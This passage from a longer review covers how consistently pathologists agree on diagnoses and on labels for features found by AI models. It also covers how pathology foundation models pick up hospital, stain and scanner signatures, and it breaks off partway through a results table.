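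The pathologists changed a third of their own diagnoses, so not all of them had a firm personal standard. Differences between people add to the disagreement, but much of it would remain even if one person did all the readings. Breast pathology has the same problem. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an earlier study in which pathologists reread their own cases after six months and repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer, 84% of DCIS and only 53% of atypia.

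The skin study also shows how strongly raw agreement depends on the mix of cases. The pathologists matched the panel in 52% of test-set readings. Elmore and colleagues estimate that agreement in ordinary practice would be 83%, because about 83% of real biopsies of this kind are in class I, where agreement is high. That average overstates the reliability of a class II diagnosis, which the panel would confirm only 26% of the time.

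### Eight experts and 792 skin lesions

Elmore and colleagues deliberately filled their test sets with difficult cases. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) instead used suspicious lesions as they arrived at eight German university hospitals. Eight international experts with a median of 34 years' experience read scanned slides of 792 lesions, along with basic facts about the patient. They classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, a mole or something else.

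All eight experts agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 720 (90.9%). Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 overall. It was 0.74 for moles and 0.73 for invasive melanomas but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanomas. Non-invasive melanomas were also the rarest category, which could have lowered their kappa. But all eight experts agreed on only ten of the 73, which confirms that the category was hard for them.

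Thin melanomas were difficult too. Of the 103 invasive melanomas no more than a millimeter thick, 34 had no majority diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 96 thicker ones.

When fewer than five experts agreed, the diagnosis went to the most experienced panel member, who decided 72 cases and diagnosed invasive melanoma in 37 of them. This member also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel. Almost a fifth of the study's 199 invasive melanomas therefore depend on one reader with an unusually low threshold for that diagnosis. Haggenmüller and colleagues have made the cases available for research, including research on diagnostic AI. A model trained on these labels could learn that reader's threshold as well as how to recognize the disease.

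### Four causes of disagreement

A low kappa can come from vague criteria, an arbitrary cutoff on a continuum, poor samples or images, or unequal training. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one condition at a time.

When criteria are vague, two people can follow the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. El Sheikh and colleagues saw this when they asked 13 breast pathology experts from the UK and Ireland to judge ten columnar cell lesions, in which tall cells line the small ducts of the breast, that a local group had already failed to agree on. The experts only had to decide whether each lesion was atypical, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.22. Later discussions revealed that some of them treated loss of polarity, meaning the cells no longer line up in one direction, as a sign of atypia, while others treated it as a sign against atypia.

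To test whether criteria are the problem, researchers can write down exactly what counts as each diagnosis and see whether the same pathologists agree more on comparable new cases. The difference between Rosai's study and Schnitt's suggests that criteria are the problem, but a proper test would keep the pathologists and the type of case the same.

A continuum causes a different problem, because readers may see the same thing but draw the line in different places. In the breast study by Elmore and colleagues, 1,495 of the 1,706 mismatches (88%) were between neighboring categories, such as benign and atypia. In Haggenmüller and colleagues' study, the share of lesions that each expert called non-invasive melanoma ranged from 4.7% to 18.6%. *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* reports a similar pattern among nine breast pathologists, some of whom tended to give low grades and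 others high ones.

Researchers can test whether pathologists disagree only about cutoffs by having them rank the slides from least to most abnormal. If their rankings match but their categories don't, they are perceiving the same property and differ only on where to put the cutoff. Merging neighboring categories is a cruder test because it removes one cutoff altogether. Merging the two lowest grades in the DCIS study reduced disagreement only slightly, so the cutoff between those grades was not the main source of disagreement.

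Pathologists can apply even an arbitrary cutoff consistently if it is explicit. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a program that taught 751 pathologists to score PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose treatment for lung cancer. The pathologists repeated their own result in 95.9% of readings at the 1% cutoff (kappa 0.87) and 91.4% at the 50% cutoff (kappa 0.83). They did the second reading a day after the first, so some may have remembered the samples.

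Sampling and image quality matter because a slide may not contain the evidence needed to settle the diagnosis, or two readers may concentrate on different parts of it. *Causes of inconsistency in diagnosing and classifying intraductal proliferations of the breast* (2000) aimed to separate the choice of field from its interpretation. One way to do this is to mark the area that everyone must judge, as in *Interobserver reproducibility of the Lagios nuclear grading system*, a study of 125 DCIS lesions. Its six pathologists also received written criteria and training slides, and met beforehand to agree on the criteria. Even so, all six gave the same grade to only 43 lesions, and five of the six agreed on another 45. Because they all judged the same marked areas, differences in the choice of area cannot explain the remaining disagreement.

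Extra material can still help when the original slide is inadequate. In one of El Sheikh and colleagues' cases, participants still disagreed after discussion. Antibody stains and deeper slices then showed a uniform population of abnormal cells, and the participants agreed that the lesion was atypical. One hospital in Haggenmüller and colleagues' study matched the expert panel in 94% of cases, while the others with enough cases to compare matched it in 81% to 83%. That hospital routinely uses antibody stains for suspicious lesions, but it also requires two pathologists for every melanoma diagnosis and often images unclear lesions before surgery, so the stains may not explain the whole difference.

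Unequal training explains part of the disagreement. In the breast study by Elmore and colleagues, pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the reference 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read at least 20. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* cites a test in which 16 melanoma experts sorted 48 lesions into the same five classes as in Elmore's skin study, with a weighted kappa of about 0.70. This is higher than the 0.42 among ordinary pathologists, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and the cases were different. Even the experts in Haggenmüller and colleagues' study disagreed about most non-invasive melanomas.

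A good test of training compares readers before and after it, using new cases each time, and preferably includes a group that gets no training. In El Sheikh and colleagues' study, kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.6 after two meetings. But the experts judged the same ten lesions both times, so they may have remembered what the group had decided. Fewer of them voted the second time, and with only ten cases, the 0.6 was compatible with a true kappa anywhere from 0.27 to 0.92. The thyroid group that created NIFTP had a stronger design in one respect, because it tested its scoring system on 26 new cases.

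### When agreement misleads

Pathologists can agree and still be wrong, as they long were about sessile serrated lesions. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they learned from the same teachers and textbooks, because they are then more likely to make the same mistakes.

In 11 of Haggenmüller and colleagues' cases, all eight experts independently gave the same diagnosis and contradicted the hospital's pathologist. The experts had no antibody stains, but the hospital's pathologist may have had some, so only further evidence about those lesions could show which diagnosis was right.

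Elmore and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their breast study. They had no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than those of the 115 pathologists they scored against it. A diagnosis that matched the panel's was therefore not necessarily correct, although using the participants' most common diagnosis as the reference in disputed cases made little difference to the results.

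Discussion can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. In El Sheikh and colleagues' study, ten of the 13 experts at first called one lesion atypical. After the meetings, six of the nine who voted said it was not. If the question has a right answer, at least one of these majorities was wrong. The patients' follow-up couldn't show which, because the researchers had chosen only women whose later biopsy was benign and whose next mammogram was normal.

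A rule for doubtful cases can raise agreement too. Flat epithelial atypia is a subtle abnormality of the cells lining the breast's ducts. El Sheikh and colleagues know of only one study that found excellent agreement on it. Readers in that study had written criteria and tutorials, but they also had instructions to call every doubtful case "not atypical". Such a rule may be sensible in a clinic, but it makes labels more uniform without showing that the doubtful lesions are harmless.

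### When disagreement misleads

A category can mark a real difference even when people apply it inconsistently. Pathologists agreed least about atypical hyperplasia in Elmore and colleagues' breast study, yet there is good evidence that it differs from usual hyperplasia. According to the 2012 WHO classification, quoted by Rosai, usual hyperplasia lacks the genetic changes characteristic of atypical ductal hyperplasia and low-grade carcinoma in situ. Walia, Ma and colleagues write in *Pathology and Current Management of Borderline Breast Epithelial Lesions* that women with atypical hyperplasia have a high cumulative risk of later breast cancer, even though pathologists don't apply the criteria uniformly.

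Genetic evidence separates atypical hyperplasia from usual hyperplasia much better than from low-grade carcinoma in situ, which has the same genetic changes. In Elmore and colleagues' study, pathologists called atypia benign in 719 readings and called it DCIS or invasive cancer in 361. Most of the disagreement was therefore at the border with benign tissue, where the biological case for a distinction is stronger. That difference is probably real but hard to see reliably on a single H&E slide.

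Inconsistent labeling also makes a real category look less predictive than it is. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain pattern later develop cancer, compared with 10% of those without it. If only half of the patients who receive the label actually have the pattern, the labeled group's rate will be about 20%. The pattern would then appear to double the risk when it actually triples it. A small study could miss the effect entirely.

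Poor agreement led some pathologists to propose new names. Rosai suggested grouping the breast lesions as "mammary intraepithelial neoplasia", much as pathologists had already combined dysplasia and carcinoma in situ of the cervix into one graded scale. Fattaneh Tavassoli, a member of Schnitt's panel, proposed a similar scheme for the ducts. The argument for these schemes is that a name shouldn't imply a sharp boundary that nobody can find. By Rosai's account, most of the WHO working group preferred in 2012 to keep the old terms. The objections were that the new scheme had no new diagnostic criteria, would not improve agreement, and would combine lesions with different molecular profiles. These objections are strong if the new scheme keeps separate grades, because pathologists would then have to make the same distinctions under other names.

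Agreement shows that people can use a name in the same way. If pathologists who had no part in creating a category apply it consistently to new slides, researchers can combine cases from different hospitals. The same applies to pathologists' ratings of model features and to their scoring of the tumor-adipose feature. Researchers need patient outcomes, genetic tests or responses to treatment to find out whether the named pattern reflects anything important about the disease. But if pathologists can't agree on which cases have the pattern, a negative result from any of these is hard to interpret, because the pattern may be unimportant or the pathologists may have labeled the wrong cases.

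## Agreement when pathologists label what a model has found

When a model picks out a pattern, there is no correct diagnosis to check pathologists' labels against. So the main early evidence that a label describes something other people can see is pathologists' agreement with one another. A few research teams have measured this agreement, and their figures depend heavily on what they asked the pathologists to do.

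### Rating 47 clusters of mesothelioma

Asbestos causes almost all cases of mesothelioma, a highly lethal cancer that usually starts in the lining around the lungs. Pathologists divide it into three types. Epithelioid tumors have cells that look somewhat like those of a normal lining, sarcomatoid tumors consist of long, thin spindle cells, and biphasic tumors contain both kinds of cell.

*A histomorphological atlas of resected mesothelioma discovered by self-supervised learning* divided 3,446 slides from 485 patients into about 3.2 million patches, each roughly 0.4 millimeters across. A clustering program linked each patch to the patches most like it, then sorted densely connected patches into 47 clusters. None was specific to a single case, and 41 appeared in more than a fifth of the cases.

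Three specialist pathologists independently rated every cluster without seeing the patients' clinical data. They sorted the clusters into epithelioid tumor, spindle cells or fibrous material, and non-tumor tissue. They also rated properties such as inflammation, dead tissue, growth pattern and how abnormal the nuclei looked. Each property had a fixed set of answers, and the paper mentions no "none of these" option.

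Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the property. For inflammation and for dead tissue, all three pathologists gave the same answer on at least half of the clusters. They agreed less about whether spindle cells were orderly, less orderly or disorderly, perhaps because that judgment is more subjective.

The paper warns against comparing these kappas with one another, because some properties had more possible answers than others and therefore more room for disagreement. The most common clusters were also often mixtures, and two pathologists can describe different parts of a mixture and both be right.

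The team also gave each cluster a title, such as "dense lymphocytes", but the kappas don't measure whether three pathologists working alone would have chosen the same titles. Rating properties has an advantage for unnamed features because a pathologist can report that the cells are spindle-shaped and disorderly, with little inflammation, without having a term for the whole pattern.

### The transitional cluster

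Cluster 22 got the title "transitional mesothelioma", an existing term for tumor that looks intermediate between epithelioid and sarcomatoid. Pathologists find this pattern hard to identify, but all three raters classified the cluster as non-epithelioid cancer.

The cluster was fairly common in tumors diagnosed as epithelioid, and it predicted poor survival among those patients. The diagnosing pathologists may have overlooked the transitional areas, or seen them and judged them too minor to change the diagnosis. They had to find these areas among everything else on the slide, whereas the three raters saw examples that the program had already grouped.

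The statistical evidence on survival is fairly weak by itself. Across all patients, the hazard ratio was about 1.04 for each 2.7-fold increase in the cluster's share of the tissue, relative to the other clusters. A hundredfold increase would correspond to a ratio of about 1.2. The p-value was 0.016, but testing 47 clusters unrelated to survival at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives on average.

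Other evidence makes the link more plausible. In a separate public collection of mesotheliomas, cluster 22 was associated with high activity of the gene for Ki67, a marker of dividing cells. The result also fits an existing view that transitional areas are an early stage in the change to sarcomatoid growth, which has a worse outlook.

Pathologists already had a term for cluster 22. The model provided a repeatable way to find and measure a pattern that people have trouble recognizing. If a term as established as "transitional" is hard to apply to whole slides, a new term for a subtle feature could easily have the same problem, even if everyone agrees on the example patches.

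### Labeling images that a model generates

Researchers can also ask pathologists to label artificial images that show what a model responds to. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) did this with the pathology foundation model UNI in *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*. They trained simple classifiers on top of UNI, one to recognize nine kinds of colorectal tissue and others to recognize up to eleven types of cancer.

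They generated two kinds of image. For a class visualization, a program starts with a random image and adjusts it 8,192 times to maximize the classifier's score for one class, such as fat. For an activation atlas, the program arranges real patches on a map according to UNI's internal response to them and divides the map into squares. For each square, it averages the responses and generates an image that produces nearly the same average. An atlas image is closer to an unnamed feature because the program doesn't aim for any class.

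Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labeled real patches and both kinds of generated image. They worked independently, saw the images in random order and didn't know the reference labels. For each image they chose one class, or "???" if they were uncertain.

The kappas below come from the preprint, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026).

| Images | Classes to choose from | Fleiss' kappa |
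|---|---|---|
| Real patches | Nine tissue classes | 0.75 |
| Activation atlas | Nine tissue classes | 0.58 |
| Class visualizations | Nine tissue classes | 0.31 |
| Activation atlas | Five cancer types | 0.59 |
| Activation atlas | The same five, adenocarcinomas merged | 0.82 |
| Activation atlas | Eleven cancer types | 0.11 |
| Activation atlas | The same eleven, adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |

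The first three rows show why a baseline matters. The same pathologists reached a kappa of 0.75 on real patches but only 0.31 on generated images of the same tissue classes, so most of the drop must come from the images rather than from the difficulty of telling the classes apart. The generated colors, for instance, don't reproduce the H&E stain. Gustav and colleagues made 42 comparisons, covering both accuracy and agreement, and real patches did better than class visualizations in all of them.

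Some class visualizations were still recognizable, including those for fat, lymphocytes, normal lining and tumor. Pathologists had more trouble with smooth muscle and the fibrous tissue around tumors, which both stain pink and contain spindle-shaped cells. They made larger errors with the eleven cancer types, such as identifying images generated for breast cancer as kidney cancer.

Merging classes raised agreement. The five-type task included colon and rectal adenocarcinomas (cancers that arise from gland-forming tissue), which look much alike. Treating them as a single class raised kappa from 0.59 to 0.82, so much of the disagreement had been about which of the two an image showed. Merging the adenocarcinomas in the eleven-type task also raised kappa, but only to 0.37, which is still low.

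The number of options explains only part of this. Two tasks each had four classes after merging, but kappa was 0.82 for the five-type task and 0.30 for the other. The five-type task had adenocarcinoma, lymphoma, sarcoma and melanoma. The other task had adenocarcinoma, two kinds of kidney cancer and a lung cancer. Pathologists probably found the other task harder because its classes look more alike.

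The "???" option was useful, but it combined two different answers. A pathologist might choose it because they can't decide between muscle and fibrous tissue, or because they clearly see a pattern that isn't on the list, and only the second reason suggests a missing term.

Leaving out the uncertain answers can also distort kappa. Gustav and colleagues caution that at least one of their kappas for the unmerged cancer types covers fewer than half of the atlas images, because they dropped every image that anyone had marked as uncertain. For the eleven-type task, kappa was 0.11, while Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that tolerates missing labels, was 0.24. A study of unnamed features should report the number of uncertain answers along with kappa, since the images that pathologists can't label may be the most interesting ones.

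### Features that cross diagnostic classes

The evaluation of *Histoscope* used a simpler task. Two blinded pathologists looked at panels of example patches, one panel per SAE feature, and judged whether each panel showed a single concept. This task suits unnamed features better than choosing from a list, because the pathologists could say yes without having a term for the concept.

The pathologists judged 82% of the panels to show a single concept. The tool had separately predicted whether each feature had a single meaning, based on how well the feature's strength picked out patches from one diagnostic class of colorectal tissue. The pathologists confirmed all 50 features that the tool had marked as single-meaning. They also saw a single concept in 32 of the 38 it had marked as mixed, mostly because those features responded to one kind of morphology that occurs in several diagnostic classes.

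Researchers often use existing classes to decide which features to examine. Anyone who discarded the "mixed" features here would have lost 32 coherent ones. A new pattern has no class yet, so its feature could easily be among those discarded.

The 32 features may still have names, since mucus, inflammation and dead tissue all occur in several diagnoses and have ordinary names. The result shows that a feature can be coherent without matching a diagnostic class. Whether it has a name must be checked separately.

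A high rate of "yes" answers also needs a control. The patches that activate a feature most strongly often resemble one another, and a pathologist who expects a common theme may find one in almost any panel. Mixing in panels of randomly chosen patches would show how often pathologists answer "yes" when no feature was used to select the patches.

### Keeping the disagreement in the training data

Most projects reduce several pathologists' answers to one label by majority vote, but Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) kept the individual answers in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. They trained their model, GleasonXAI, on terms that pathologists had applied to 1,015 small cores of prostate tissue. These are established terms rather than labels for patterns found by a model, so the study shows how well pathologists agree on ordinary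 vocabulary when they have to mark exactly where it applies.

Three pathologists from an international team of 54 described each core. They worked inside outlines that already showed the Gleason pattern, so they could see the grade, but they could disagree with it. They chose from a list of detailed descriptions, which the researchers then grouped into broader terms such as "cribriform glands".

Pathologists who disliked all the choices could write their own answer, but according to the 2024 preprint, the researchers replaced each of these answers with the nearest entry on their list. This made the data easier to train on but removed any evidence that the list was missing a term.

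The three pathologists agreed less as the terms became more detailed. The table shows the share of the tissue area that had a majority label and the share that all three labeled the same way.

| Level of detail | At least two agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 97.5% | 61.3% |
| Broader terms | 86.4% | 45.4% |
| Detailed descriptions | 67.8% | 30.0% |

Mittmann and colleagues also calculated kappa for whether each term applied anywhere in a core. Among the broader terms, kappa averaged 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands across groups of three pathologists. Overall kappa was only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single cells. For comedonecrosis, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.85 across the groups, partly because the term was rare.

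A soft label records how the votes split. Suppose two pathologists mark a spot as cribriform and the third marks it as poorly formed glands. The soft label is 67% cribriform and 33% poorly formed glands, whereas a majority vote would record 100% cribriform. If all three disagree, a majority vote gives no label, and training has to skip that spot. The pathologists reached no majority on the broader terms for 13.6% of the tissue area, but soft labels let the researchers use all of it.

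One of the loss functions they tried, cross-entropy, shows how the split affects training:

loss = −Σ y_c log p_c

Here y_c is the share of votes for term c, and p_c is the probability the model gives it. The loss is smallest when the probabilities match the votes. In the example, a model that predicts 67% and 33% has a loss of 0.64, while one that predicts 99% and 1% has a loss of 1.54. If the majority label were the only target, those losses would be 0.41 and 0.01, so training would push the model toward a certainty the pathologists didn't have.

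Mittmann and colleagues trained models on the broader terms with a cross-entropy loss and scored them on how well they located the Gleason patterns. The models trained on soft labels averaged 0.63 on an overlap score where 1 is perfect, and those trained on majority labels averaged 0.17. When they trained models directly on Gleason patterns, where pathologists agreed more, the two kinds of label worked about equally well. Soft labels therefore seem most useful for terms that experts dispute. The final version of GleasonXAI uses the same soft labels with a loss function based on overlap instead of cross-entropy.

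Three votes give only a rough estimate of how experts would divide. The share for any term can only be 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, and a soft label doesn't show whether a split vote reflects ambiguous tissue or one person's mistake. The minority view can also disappear again when the model's output is displayed, because the usual map shows only the most probable term at each spot. For example, GleasonXAI gave comedonecrosis some probability but almost never ranked it first.

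Soft labels can also help name features. Zafeiriou and colleagues used these same vote shares to tie SAE features to prostate terms, so their labels reflect the panel's disagreements as well as its shared judgments. Researchers could record votes on an unnamed feature in the same way, with "no term fits" as a possible answer.

### What to compare an agreement figure with

A kappa of 0.5 for a feature's label is hard to judge alone. Pathologists don't agree perfectly even on many of the terms they use every day, so the best comparison is how well the pathologists who labeled the feature agree on established categories when given the same kind of images and the same answer choices.

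Gustav and colleagues come closest to this. The same four people used the same nine classes for both sets of images, and atlas images scored 0.58 while real patches scored 0.75. The mesothelioma team found that their kappas were similar to published ones for several diagnostic tasks in mesothelioma. This comparison is weaker because the published figures came from other pathologists, using different cases and answers.

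A better study would mix panels for known categories with panels for unnamed features, without telling the pathologists which were which. The known categories should range from easy, such as fat, to difficult, such as poorly formed glands. They should also be about as common in the test as the unnamed features, because kappa depends on how common a finding is. "I'm not sure" and "I see a pattern but have no term for it" should be separate answers.

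If the pathologists then reach a kappa of 0.50 on an unnamed feature and 0.55 on poorly formed glands, they can apply the new label about as consistently as a term that already affects prostate grading. But if they reach 0.90 on every established category of similar difficulty, the same 0.50 suggests that the label is vague or that the feature is a mixture. If they reach only 0.18 on both the new label and an established category, the new label would still be too unreliable to be of much use for collecting cases.

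## How a feature can track the hospital or the slide instead of the disease

Pathologists can agree completely about what a feature shows even when it has nothing to do with the disease. For example, a dark purple stain is easy to recognize. If the hospital that uses it also treats the sickest patients, a feature that detects dark purple will predict death, and neither good agreement nor a high hazard ratio will reveal that the feature tracks the hospital rather than the disease.

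### Two hospitals and one stain

Suppose a team wants to predict a mutation from slides and collects 500 tumors from each of two hospitals. Hospital A uses a darker stain than hospital B, and one of the model's features responds only to the dark stain.

| | Mutated | Not mutated | Prediction from the feature | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 100 | All mutated | 400 of 500 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 400 | None mutated | 400 of 500 |

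The feature classifies 800 of the 1,000 tumors correctly, or 80%. Its AUROC is also 0.80. If someone draws one mutated and one unmutated tumor at random, there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance that the mutated one comes from A and the other from B, and the feature ranks such pairs correctly. There is a 32% chance that both come from the same hospital. The feature gives them the same score, which counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

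Within either hospital, every tumor gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the feature separates nothing.

Holding back some patients for testing doesn't reveal the problem if they come from the same two hospitals, because the feature will again be right about 80% of the time. Accuracy at a third hospital can also be misleading. If that hospital uses a light stain and 10% of its tumors have the mutation, the feature will call every tumor unmutated and be right 90% of the time. With a dark stain, it would be right 10% of the time, but the AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases.

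A feature might respond to both a dark stain and the dark nuclei of mutated tumors. It would score above 0.5 within each hospital, but probably lower than when the hospitals are pooled. The difference between the two scores is a rough measure of how much the hospital contributes to the pooled score.

### Hospital signatures in a public collection

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals, and researchers have trained many pathology models on it. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied over 3,000 TCGA patients across six types of cancer.

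The hospitals' patients differed in age, ancestry, tumor stage and the frequency of some mutations. Among the larger contributors of breast cancer slides, only two hospitals had a majority of patients whose cancer progressed within three years. A feature that detected slides from those two hospitals would therefore seem to predict progression.

Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital had submitted a slide, and it did this well, with an average AUROC ranging from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so most of the signal probably came from how the hospitals prepared and scanned the tissue. Stain normalization, in which software makes the colors of different slides more alike, lowered the AUROC, but it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

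To find out how much this inflated other results, they trained models to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic properties, using two versions of cross-validation. In both, they divided the patients into three parts, trained a model on two and tested it on the third, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. In the usual version, a hospital's patients can be spread across all three parts. In the stricter version, each hospital's patients stay together in one part, so a model is never tested on a hospital it trained on. An optimization program assigned the hospitals so that the property was balanced as evenly as possible across the three parts.

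| Property | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *RNF43* mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| *ALK* fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The models could predict 56 of the properties when hospitals were mixed. Of these, 51 had a lower AUROC when hospitals were kept apart, and 20 were no longer detectable. Many of the drops were small, and the average across all 58 properties was 0.069. Properties with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumor grade and the lobular type of breast cancer, changed little or not at all, and the same was true of some mutations, including *BRAF* in colorectal cancer.

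Some of the 20 failures may not be due to shortcuts, because some of the mutations were rare and their AUROC could have fallen by chance. Howard and colleagues also note that keeping hospitals apart can hide a true biological link that exists at only one of them. Still, the result shows that a good AUROC from mixed hospitals can be weak evidence that a model has learned the biology.

When patient characteristics differ between hospitals, a model may learn to predict them from the stain. The University of Chicago was the only hospital whose breast cancer patients in TCGA were mostly of African ancestry. Models trained on mixed hospitals wrongly predicted African ancestry for patches from its European-ancestry patients more often than models that were not. The comparison included only three such patients, but the mechanism is plausible because the stain is on every patch and ancestry mostly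 isn't visible.

A feature can predict survival by the same route. Women of African ancestry with breast cancer have a worse prognosis, and Howard and colleagues list delayed and inadequate treatment among the possible reasons. A feature that tracks a hospital's stain could therefore predict who dies because it correlates with who got poor care. The association with outcome would be real, but it would provide no information about the tumor.

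Training on a medical task doesn't remove hospital signatures either. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides. Features from the network trained on everyday photographs identified the hospital with 70% accuracy. Features from the network trained to classify cancer types, not hospitals, did so with more than 86% accuracy.

### How strongly foundation models encode the hospital

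Pathology foundation models may still pick up hospital differences, even though they train on far more varied slides than these earlier networks. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that training without labels is meant to capture any difference between images, including technical ones.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this in ten models. They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five sources of tissue, and found each patch's 50 nearest neighbors, meaning the patches with the most similar embeddings. They then calculated a robustness index:

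R = (neighbors with the same cancer type) / (neighbors from the same hospital)

Each count is a total over all the patches. If R is below 1, a patch's neighbors are more likely to share its hospital than its cancer type. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h, the model that *SCALE* uses, scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

The meaning of an index of 1 depends on how many cancer types and hospitals are in the collection. If slides were split evenly among ten cancer types and two hospitals, an embedding that encoded neither would have about 10% of a slide's neighbors from the same cancer type and 50% from the same hospital, giving an R of 0.2. Witte and colleagues therefore adjust both counts for chance in their version of the index. The problem is smaller here because there were five cancer types and five hospitals, though some hospitals had no slides for some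 cancers.

De Jong and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the embeddings. The classifiers using UNI2-h embeddings identified the hospital with 96% accuracy and the cancer type with 75%. This comparison puts cancer type at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the stain affects every patch, while some patches may not contain enough tissue structure to show which organ they came from.

The way the models made mistakes is more worrying. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbors and looked at the neighbors that caused wrong answers. If hospitals didn't matter, about 20% of these neighbors would come from the same hospital as the patch. With Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbor came from the same hospital more than 95% of the time.

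Kömen and colleagues extended the work to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers, and found that every model still encoded technical differences. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, reports 88% to 98% accuracy in identifying the hospital. In one case, a classifier labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

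*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the models in Kömen and colleagues' work scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised index where 1 would mean full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Correcting the colors and then the embeddings reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

A model can encode the hospital without every feature depending on it. The hospital might strongly affect a few hundred features and barely affect others, so a figure such as 96% is a reason to check each feature but doesn't justify rejecting them all.

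### The same slide on different scanners

When slides from two hospitals differ, it is hard to separate the effect of the scanner from the effects of the stain and the patients. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five machines. The tissue and stain were identical, so any difference between the embeddings of the same slide had to come from digitization.

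In a test of 13 pathology models and one network trained on ordinary photographs, most encoded clear differences between scanners, and none was reliably robust to them. Classifiers for tumor grade and for proteins that guide treatment usually kept a similar AUROC from one scanner to the next, but their calibration changed. Among tumors that a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of being high-grade, about 70% should be high-grade.

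AUROC can miss a change in feature strength between scanners because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a feature has strengths of 2, 4 and 6 in three tumors on one scanner, and 1, 2 and 3 in the same tumors on another. The order is the same, so the AUROC is too. But a laboratory that counts the feature as present above 3.5 will find it in two tumors on the first scanner and none on the second.

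Thiringer and colleagues found that robustness to scanners did not simply depend on the number of training slides, the size of the model or how new it was. This differs somewhat from the link Kömen and colleagues found with training data, but scanners are only one of the differences between hospitals. Models trained on images and text seemed to have an advantage in both studies.

Researchers can reduce scanner effects without retraining the foundation model. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) uses other areas of a slide to predict how the scanner has shifted a patch's embedding. The correction shrank the average distance between embeddings of the same tissue on two scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%, so most of the distance remained.

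Other researchers adjust the smaller model that makes the prediction. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) added a penalty for sensitivity to technical differences when training such models on 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients. Accuracy and robustness both improved, which suggests that the technical information had been making predictions less accurate.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumors with controlled changes in stain and scanner. Some foundation models, including Virchow, still performed fairly well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with different stains. The classifiers of Thiringer and colleagues also mostly kept their AUROC.

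### Folds, blur and pen marks

Other shortcuts come from individual slides. The tissue can fold as a technician lays it on the glass, air bubbles and debris can get under the cover, and the scanner can focus at the wrong depth. Le and colleagues found SAE features for several of these flaws, and Wulczyn and colleagues found a cluster of out-of-focus patches in their colorectal study.

Such a feature is harmless if the flaw occurs at random, but it becomes a shortcut when the flaw is more common in one group of patients. For example, pathologists sometimes circle a tumor in ink, so ink can predict cancer even in a patch that contains no tumor. Blur could predict death if it is more common on slides from decades ago, when treatment was worse.

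These features are usually easier to deal with than a stain difference, because a person looking at the top patches can see the ink or the blur. Pathologists can then have the model ignore them, as PICASSO did with tissue folds. A slight shift in color or sharpness across all of a hospital's slides is much harder to notice, especially when the top patches come from only one hospital.

### Finding and suppressing scanner features

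EXPOSE, the method from Witte and colleagues, finds such features without anyone looking at them. It uses 8,141 small spots of prostate tissue from one hospital in Hamburg, each scanned on two machines from different manufacturers. The researchers trained an SAE with 3,840 features on embeddings from both sets of scans, then trained a linear classifier to tell from the features which machine had produced an image.

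A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, so the features that most strongly indicate a particular scanner are easy to find. Witte and colleagues set the 256 or 3,500 highest-ranked features for the second scanner to zero. They then used only scans from the first scanner to train another classifier to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within five years.

They tested this classifier on both scanners and on four other sets of images. Three came from slices that were much thinner, much thicker or stained for about ten times as long as usual, and the fourth came from a different part of the prostate.

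| Average AUROC | Original embedding | SAE, no features removed | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
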